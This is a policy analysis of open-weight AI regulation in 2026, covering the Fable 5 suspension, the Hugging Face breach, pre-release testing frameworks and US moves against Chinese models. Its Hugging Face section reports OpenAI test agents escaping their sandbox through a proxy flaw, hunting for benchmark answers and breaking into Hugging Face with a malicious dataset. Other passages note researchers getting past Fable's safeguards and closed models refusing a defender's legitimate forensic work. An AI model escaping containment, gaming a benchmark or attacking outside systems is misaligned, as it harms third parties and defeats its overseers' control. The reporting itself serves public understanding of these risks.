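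The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5. These are Anthropic's tests of its own product, but if they are right, the order removed one model for something many others could still do.

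On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used the time to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

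Europeans saw the shutdown as a warning. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had long known they depended on American technology but had never been on the side that "has to face the kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, called it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. A European Commission spokesperson said it showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, though European experts disagreed about what to do next, according to The Decoder.

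Supporters of open weights argue that if European companies had been running downloaded copies of a model, an order to its developer could have stopped new downloads but not the copies already in use. Instead, customers lost access without notice or a say in the decision. The argument holds whatever the government's motive was. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year, and others blamed the company for advertising its own model as dangerous.

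The episode did limited practical damage. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on it, and those that had could go back to Opus 4.8. Open weights would also remove only one form of dependence. A European company that runs K3 still relies on Moonshot to publish the next version and probably on American chips, some of which are under export controls.

Closed access also had an advantage here, because Anthropic could suspend the model while it investigated and then apply a new filter to every user at once. The advantage was small if the Amazon finding was as minor as Anthropic maintains, but it would be large for a serious flaw.

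### The Hugging Face intrusion

Just over a week after Fable 5 returned, AI agents broke into the model hub Hugging Face. The attack became the most widely cited evidence that defenders need open weights, although the agents ran on closed models.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure their full ability, it had made the models less likely to refuse such work and left off the filters it applies to its public products. According to OpenAI (2026), the test machines had no direct internet connection but could install software through an internal proxy. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and worked their way through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have solutions to the benchmark and went looking for them.

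The agents began by taking over a code-testing service that a customer of another company, Modal Labs, had left open to the public, and they used it as a base for the rest of the campaign. The service had no direct network path into Hugging Face, according to the forensic account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), so the agents got in with a malicious dataset. It exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes datasets, which let the agents run their own code on one of its machines. From there they collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

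Hugging Face dates the attack to 9–13 July and counts about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). A later review by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had taken part, not one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI eventually said that an internal research model was the main driver and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

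#### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the incident. To work out what the agents had done, the company's staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and they first tried closed models. This meant submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

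Anthropic had said on 30 June that Fable's new filter would block harmless requests more often. The filter may have contributed to the refusals, though Fable's safeguards were already deliberately broad.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and ran it on its own machines. The model has a permissive MIT licence, according to Nvidia (2026), so the company needed nobody's approval to use it. Hugging Face's AI agents reconstructed the attack's timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days. Because GLM-5.2 ran locally, Hugging Face did not send the attack data, or the stolen credentials in it, outside the company.

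Hugging Face reported that the attackers had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

#### What the case can show

The incident is good evidence that a defender may need a model that no provider can stop them from using. It also supports the signatories' warning about closed models. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked another company. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could not tell whose models were responsible. OpenAI publicly took responsibility five days later.

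But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and there are other ways to fix the problem. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders greater use of its models' security abilities. The programme helps only those who enrol before an attack, and they still have to send their data to OpenAI, but it doesn't require anyone to publish weights. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without difficulty. Looser filters on closed models would also have helped Hugging Face.

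Supporters sometimes credit GLM-5.2 with more than Hugging Face did. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia and several partners launched an alliance for open security tools on 27 July and cited the breach as one that GLM-5.2 had helped to contain. Hugging Face's own disclosure describes using the model to analyse the log. The company did not say which model had helped detect the attack, and it also closed the weaknesses and rebuilt the affected machines.

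A single case also can't show how often open-weight models help attackers. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and a criminal who uses it to plan a break-in has no reason to publish a report. Hugging Face is an unusual victim, too, because it has AI specialists on staff and the hardware to run a large model. A small business under attack might have the right to run GLM-5.2 but no machine with enough memory for it.

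### What the signatories stand to gain

Most of the companies that signed the letter have a commercial reason to want open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and every business that hosts its own model is a potential customer. Such businesses matter more to Nvidia as two of its large customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, develop their own chips. Replit builds products on other companies' models and benefits when those models are cheap. Hugging Face's site depends on developers having models to share, and Mistral publishes open weights itself.

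The closed developers have the opposite interest, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google depend on selling access to models that nobody else can host. Restrictions on open-weight competitors could bring them customers. Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories, which he called a duopoly, of wanting the government to eliminate that competition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post on the company's behalf that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He acknowledged that a ban on Chinese ones would shield American companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

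OpenAI signed the letter, but its position is the hardest to determine. Shortly before the letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The Information's *OpenRouter Financials Suggest Steep Price For Possible Acquirer Stripe* described the two as quietly lobbying in Washington to make sure that government reviews also covered competitors such as Meta, and raising alarms about Chinese open models.

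These actions are not strictly contradictory. Neither report describes OpenAI as asking for a ban, and a company can want governments to review powerful models while opposing a ban on them. Its spokesperson told Axios that progress in China was no argument against openness but did show the need for a national framework. OpenAI also publishes its own open-weight model. But the letter defends distillation as a normal and widely used technique, while OpenAI has been warning about distillation by competitors. The letter does make an exception for "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which may have been enough for OpenAI.

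Forlini suggests that OpenAI may also be motivated by fear of government control over which models it can release. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, weeks after the order against Anthropic. A precedent for banning one kind of model could later be used to ban another.

None of these interests makes an argument false, but they matter most where outsiders cannot check a claim. Anyone can compare the prices of Composer 2 and Claude, while the claim that open weights make the world safer depends on predictions about potential attackers.

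### Attackers and defenders

The main objection to free release is that it may help attackers more than defenders. Amodei gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Vaccines and other defences could take years to develop and distribute, even if defenders had the same model.

The signatories reply that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to detect, simulate and respond to new threats. Open models also let many teams look for vulnerabilities and fix them. Supporters often add that criminals will obtain open-weight models whatever the law says, so a ban would mostly stop law-abiding people from using them.

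This is a reasonable answer for computer security, where attackers and the people who repair flaws can use the same skill to find them. By 16 July, three days after the attack ended, Hugging Face had closed the weaknesses that let the agents in, although many organisations install updates slowly. The argument does not answer Amodei's example, however. The letter does not discuss biology, and giving more people a copy of a model does not shorten clinical trials or build vaccine factories.

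The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". For a closed model, a government can wait for evidence of harm and then have the provider change or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model has, by the signatories' account, lost control of it by then. Their standard works if the first harms are small, as Alexander expects, or if someone can demonstrate the danger before release. In the letter, the signatories support rigorous evaluation but do not propose requiring developers to pass any test before publishing the weights.

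## The case for testing models before their weights are released

Dario Amodei declined to sign the open letter, which left out safety testing. In a post that Anthropic published in late July 2026, he supports a government requirement to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Under this approach, the decision to publish weights would depend on what the model can do, and governments would not ban open weights as a category or leave the choice entirely to the developer.

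### Amodei's position

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries about those with dangerous capabilities because developers lose control of them once the weights are released. But he sees no point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, since a biological attack is unlikely to come from a legitimate American business.

Testing is one of three measures Amodei supports, and it addresses what he calls his secondary concern. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. To prevent that, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation. He hardly cares whether such a government publishes its models, and he thinks the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the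 Chinese army. But these two measures would also slow the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, so he can sincerely oppose a ban and still favour policies that would leave fewer such models to download.

Amodei also wants testing to settle whether open weights add risk, instead of having either side assume the answer. Tests can measure a model's capabilities, but not how fast hospitals and water companies will install security updates, which also affects the balance between attackers and defenders. He doesn't specify how capable is "sufficiently capable", who would run the tests, or what result should stop a release. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 goes further on several of these points.

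### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in risky domains, and they want to avoid burdening the rest. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai, so they were helping to write guidance for their own employer. To judge how much capability is too much, they consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where the model runs, and under what rules and supervision.
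- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from criminals to careless operators to faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** the skills that make a particular harm possible, especially any skill whose absence would stop an attacker.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because DNA suppliers screen their orders.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three outpace what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues offer no formula for this and ask for an overall judgment.

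Suppose two companies build models that are equally good at breaking into computers. One keeps its model closed and controls who uses it, while the other publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model on machines that nobody supervises. Evaluators can reasonably judge the closed model as customers will use it, with its refusals and filters working, but they have to judge the open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it through tuning. The open model therefore crosses the threshold at a lower level of skill, and Tse and colleagues want developers to set their limits for open weights accordingly.

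Resilience can also be a reason to release weights, since they reach defenders too, as they did at Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues think shared safety work might allow higher limits over time. They add that whether a model is acceptable can depend on the resilience of "the receiving society". This standard is awkward for open weights, which have no single receiving society. A developer may publish a model in a country with excellent cyber defences, and people in every other country can download it the same day.

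The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously tuned versions | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, admit vetted researchers and auditors, or offer the model as a service while evaluating a release |
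| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in biological threats or cyber offence | Suspend or postpone the release until a new evaluation |

The rules for open-weight and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A closed provider can sell a yellow-zone model for years under its usual controls, but the developer of an open-weight model loses those controls once the weights are published. If a model is found after release to belong in the red zone, the only remedy under the framework is to ask hosts, defenders and others to limit the damage.

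Tse and colleagues also propose scaling the testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model ahead of them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well behind would need only a simple check, because a model that repeats what is already available adds little risk. But they warn that small additions accumulate. If ten releases in a row each raised the total risk by 10%, it would end up about 2.6 times as high, although none of the ten looked alarming next to the one before. A developer who compares a new model only with the latest competitor would miss this increase, so Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the longer trend as well.

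The framework is voluntary, and developers judge their own models. It omits loss of control from its list of risks because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. Amodei would still test models for alignment.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai had already tried a staged release. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Tse and colleagues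 present the release as an example of good practice, but Z.ai is among the contributors, so this is partly self-assessment.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the hacking skill as "emergent" and says that it "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. Both accounts can be true, but a developer that trains a model for a skill has little reason to be surprised by it and can plan the safety tests in advance.

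The two-week delay had some value for defenders. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. The delay gave the partners time to look for more and the projects time to fix some of them. It was less convincing as a test because Z.ai announced its length at the beginning, which made it more like a notice period than a test the model could fail. The model card has dozens of capability scores but no results from the partners' evaluation.

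After two weeks of restricted access, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 under an MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their strongest models for security work. By early September, Hugging Face listed about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in the past month, along with three tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Z.ai had acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control what people did with the model.

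### Thinking Machines and Inkling

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the American company Thinking Machines on 31 July 2026, sets out a rule for each step of a release: "choose the most open option the evidence supports". The company might first let a small group use a model through its service, then open it to the public with monitoring, and then offer hosted tuning. It would publish the weights last, if at all.

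The first stage lets early users find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted defenders can tune the model into tools that detect attacks, and safety researchers can study its internals under controlled conditions. Monitored public use shows what misuse people attempt while the company can still cut off their access. The company admits that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but that every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them.

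Inkling, the company's first model, did not go through this sequence. Thinking Machines put its weights on Hugging Face on 15 July, the same day it opened the model for hosted tuning, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Before the release, the company's own staff tested Inkling for dangerous knowledge and for misuse in text, images and audio. Four outside organisations also got early access: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and tested those. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

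This standard is relative, and it has the weakness that Tse and colleagues warn about, since each release raises the baseline for the next. Thinking Machines concedes that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It held back Inkling-Small until it had tested that model too, even though the larger model was already public.

In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than those American laboratories usually publish. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, what should pause a release, or how to measure whether society is ready. A regulator would need answers to all three questions. The company also has a commercial interest, because it sells hosted tuning through a product called Tinker, and any rule that kept strong models at the hosted stage for longer could bring it customers.

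### How rarely developers test for open release

Inkling received more testing than most open-weight models do. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that most existing tests suit closed models and miss the risks specific to publishing weights, and they propose four evaluation practices proportionate to those risks. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

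GLM-5.3 and Inkling came out after the review ended, so practice may have improved since. But even if both developers were careful, people would still be at risk from models released by less careful ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They give the example of Meta, which published its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. This freedom for each company to set its own standard is the best argument for making tests compulsory. A developer that delays a release is the only one to lose by it, and the delay achieves little if a competitor publishes an equivalent model the next week.

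### The American testing programme

The United States has chosen a voluntary programme. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for AI hacking skills and use it to identify "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then give the government early access, so that trusted partners can strengthen their defences before release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

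A May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even if every company took part, the programme would fall well short of Amodei's proposal, because it covers hacking but not biology, and no test result can block a release.

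The administration finished the detailed rules by 3 August and went through them with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models. That week the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, spoke of the "tremendous role" of open-source AI and warned that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and soon be obsolete. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes the exemption as a setback for Amodei.

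The exemption leaves out open-weight models, for which early access would matter most. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 three weeks after its launch, but the developer of an open-weight model has to find problems before releasing the weights. The exemption may have had a practical reason, though. Moonshot was never likely to give the American government an unreleased model, so including open-weight models in the programme would mainly have slowed down Moonshot's American competitors.

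The position may have changed within days. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models in its testing once they reached frontier-level capability. Nothing made public since shows whether it did. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the rules were still secret on 10 September. That month, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact.

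The government also has little capacity to test models. Its testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which critics feared would let politics influence the findings. If the government now tests open-weight models before release, the public cannot see the results.

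### The Manhattan Institute's exchange

Testing before release can also be part of a policy to get more models published. America's leading AI laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this protection only to laboratories that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

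The schedule matters because American companies publish weights irregularly, so a business can't plan around the next release and picks Qwen or DeepSeek instead. The companies hold back even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The Manhattan Institute reasons that they would lose less by publishing if they could legally work together to prevent distillation.

A suitable model would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away its developer's valuable methods. The Manhattan Institute believes such models exist, but only within a narrow range. GLM-5.3 probably made that range narrower, at least for security work, because an American model that beats it would need the same skills that led Z.ai to delay. The evaluators would also face pressure both to pass models and to fail them. A laboratory that wanted its antitrust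 protection would push for a pass, while one that preferred to keep its model closed might welcome a fail, since it could then keep the protection without publishing anything. The exchange works only if the evaluators are independent of both kinds of laboratory.

### The burden on smaller developers

A common objection to compulsory tests is that large companies can afford them and small ones can't. The cost depends on the test. Asking a model a few thousand questions is cheap, but finding out what a malicious tuner could turn it into requires tuning it as they would. If that tuning used as much computing as Harvey's tuning of Kimi K3, it would be a minor expense for a company that can train a model like K3 but a serious one for a university.

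Amodei's exemption for less capable models removes much of this burden if regulators set the limit sensibly. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that when two tests are equally effective, a regulator should accept the less burdensome one. To apply this principle, researchers would have to record how burdensome and how effective their tests are. Shared tools can also reduce the burden. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), Nvidia worked with Microsoft and other partners to build Model Risk Bench, a free suite for evaluating models and correcting weaknesses, which it released on 1 December. Both companies signed the open letter, which shows that companies can support open weights and also build the tests.

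Unequal limits are a bigger problem than fees. Amodei's rule applies to open and closed models alike, but if regulators adopt the reasoning of Tse and colleagues, an open-weight model will fail at a level of skill that is allowed in a closed model. Anthropic could then keep selling its model while an open competitor had to withhold an equally capable one. This difference is justified only to the extent that the closed model's safeguards work, and Amazon's researchers got past those of Fable 5 within days of its launch. A fair rule would therefore require testing a closed provider's filters as aggressively as an open model's weights.

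Who writes the rules also matters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent agency that would give companies a significant say in safety reviews. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely regulate themselves. The largest companies would be best placed to use that influence, and nearly all of them have a stake in how strictly the agency treats open weights.

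### Developers in other countries

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has as much reason as anyone to fear biological weapons. Some evidence supports this view. A Chinese developer delayed a model on safety grounds and helped write the framework, and Tse and colleagues report that a Chinese national standards committee has called for stronger safety measures in the open-source ecosystem. But all of this is voluntary, and relations between the US and China are poor. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia chips and improperly distilling American models.

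A government can test a foreign open-weight model without the developer's help, but normally only after release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the American testing centre, CAISI, finished assessing it on 8 July. The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release (CAISI, 2026). Such a test can warn defenders and help businesses choose a model, but it comes too late to stop anyone from obtaining the weights.

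Compulsory testing in one country would therefore control that country's developers and little else. It might still be worthwhile if those developers were ahead, because the rule would then cover the most dangerous open-weight model. At present, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

### Tuning after the test

A model that passes safety tests may become dangerous after someone else tunes it, so developers can try such tuning themselves before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles in a coding environment. They then compared the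 tuned versions with other open and closed models.

Thinking Machines describes a narrower test. It tuned Inkling to stop refusing, which shows what knowledge and skills the model already has, whereas OpenAI also tried to teach its model new skills. This difference matters because tuning can add a lot of capability. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from later training. On ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were trying to solve when they attacked Hugging Face, GLM-5.2 solved 39 of 869 tasks with a six-hour limit, and GLM-5.3 solved 130. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than two months after publishing GLM-5.2. A test that only removed GLM-5.2's refusals would have badly underestimated how capable the same base model could become with more training.

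Z.ai is an extreme case. It had its own training data and knew the model thoroughly, so few tuners could repeat what it did. Tse and colleagues ask developers to test again whenever they materially change a model's data, training methods or tools. That would cover a company like Z.ai but not an anonymous tuner who uploads an altered copy to a hub. Casper and colleagues point out that hubs hold too many models for anyone to check them all this way, since simulating an attack on each one means paying to tune it.

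Any test of this kind uses limited resources, and its result holds only for attackers who can do no more than the testers did. A regulator would learn much more from "passed after 200 chip-hours of hostile tuning" than from "passed", especially about a model that well-resourced actors want to alter.

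## The case for restricting some open-weight models

Several American politicians want limits on open-weight models that apply regardless of test results. They give three main reasons, often in the same speech: the strongest open-weight models come from China, American officials accuse their developers of copying from American models, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

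These reasons apply to different models. The Qwen model that summarises Airbnb's support calls is Chinese, but few people fear that it will help someone build a weapon. An American company could publish a far more dangerous model with no connection to China. A ban on Chinese models would stop Airbnb from using Qwen but leave the American model available.

Almost no prominent advocate of limits wants to ban open weights altogether. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, asked the Commerce Department to bar government agencies and their contractors from using Chinese models. In the same letter, he urged the administration to support an American ecosystem of open models, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. The two House committees that investigated Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash also want both measures.

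### Chinese origin

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China compare Chinese AI to Huawei. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The two committees expect Chinese AI to be harder to remove. A company can download a model, tune it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies then build into theirs, which makes the model harder to find than a radio on a cell tower.

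The committees also argue that a developer's priorities shape its models' answers, and that Chinese developers are increasingly accountable to Beijing. They see free release as a strategy for making other countries dependent. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Once customers depend on a model, its developer can change the terms. The committees point to new licences, such as Kimi K3's, that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

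The comparison with Huawei works well for tracing but less well for dependence. A cut-off would deny American companies the next version of a model, but they could keep using the one they have already downloaded. Replacing a model is also less work than rebuilding a phone network, even if DoorDash is right that it takes six months.

The committees made twelve recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak, they want to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. Composer 2's list would have included Kimi K2.5. When someone finds a flaw in a base model from any country, buyers could check the list to see whether their product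 uses it. But the list would depend on each supplier passing on complete and accurate information.

There is little evidence of harm so far. The investigation did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered an attack or leaked sensitive information because of a Chinese model. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) calls the committees' account of specific risks "a bit handwavy", because ordinary tests can miss problems in any AI system. Uren is reassured that DoorDash treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

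DoorDash may not be typical, though. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, expects companies and utilities to ignore security to cut costs. A small water utility has fewer people to check a model than DoorDash does, and a mistake would hurt its customers. This is a better argument for the infrastructure restriction than anything the committees found at the three companies.

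Cotton argues that a Chinese model may contain a back door and that an audit gives only limited assurance. This is a reasonable basis for banning Chinese models from government systems. An agency can choose another model, and it doesn't need proof of a back door to decide that the risk isn't worth the savings. The same standard would be too strict for business in general, because nobody can prove that an American model has no back door either.

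#### The DeepSeek order

The government has already imposed such a ban on one company. On 24 July 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. The department published the order in October. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, but not national security systems, which other officials control. Agencies can ask for exceptions, for example if they could not otherwise carry out a critical task.

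Federal contractors must check for DeepSeek in what they supplied to the government and in the tools they used for the work, including anything from subcontractors. They have three business days to report any they find, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

Mullin's reasons apply more to DeepSeek's own app than to its weights. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, his reasons are that DeepSeek stores data in China, collects personal information, and may have to hand over what people type if the Chinese government asks. These concerns don't apply when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own machines. The department also said the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited was about DeepSeek's iPhone app.

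A contractor may also struggle to decide how far back to trace a model's origins. The order plainly covers a tool that runs DeepSeek's weights, but it is less clear whether it covers another company's model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers. The company selling that model might not know it was trained that way.

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. The committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models, Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports.

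Congress has not enacted any of these proposals, and the two chairmen will lose their posts in January, when Democrats take control of the House. But in June 2025 two Democrats joined two Republicans in sponsoring a bill to bar Chinese AI from federal agencies, according to AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025). A rule for federal systems is therefore more likely than most of the other proposals to survive the change of majority.

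#### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Republican congressman Gabe Evans has proposed a milder response, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. It would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries. The assessments would cover data security, accuracy, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), from his office, lists no prohibition on using the foreign models.

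The state newspaper Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of double standards, because the government would promote American models while publicising only the risks of foreign ones. The criticism has some merit, since the department would compare American and foreign models on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, but Evans's office does not mention comparing their risks. The government would tell a hospital choosing between Qwen and gpt-oss much more about how Qwen might fail than about how gpt-oss might.

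### Distillation and chips

The second complaint is about how Chinese developers make their models. American companies spend heavily on training frontier models. If a competitor can distil one of these models through fake accounts and give the result away, the competitor undercuts the company that paid for the research.

Mahmood (2026), of the conservative America First Policy Institute, told Congress in April that China is short of capital, talent and chips and must increasingly compete through illegitimate means. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) told Airbnb that month that Chinese laboratories steal capabilities from American systems, then redistribute them worldwide as open-weight models. The committees also argue that the copies lack the originals' safety protections, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms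 over exploitation, security risks*.

They accept that distillation can be legitimate but object to doing it with false accounts, through proxy networks or against a provider's terms. Their proposed American open-weight initiative would include "lawful access" to frontier models for training, which appears to mean distillation with permission.

#### The accusations against Moonshot

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made his accusations against Moonshot on 22 July, five days before the company published K3's weights. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, he said Moonshot may have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation of American models and may have trained on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain. Moonshot denied the distillation charge, and several AI researchers questioned whether the charge was technically plausible, GZERO Media reported.

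In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, broadened the accusation, linking six companies to industrial-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

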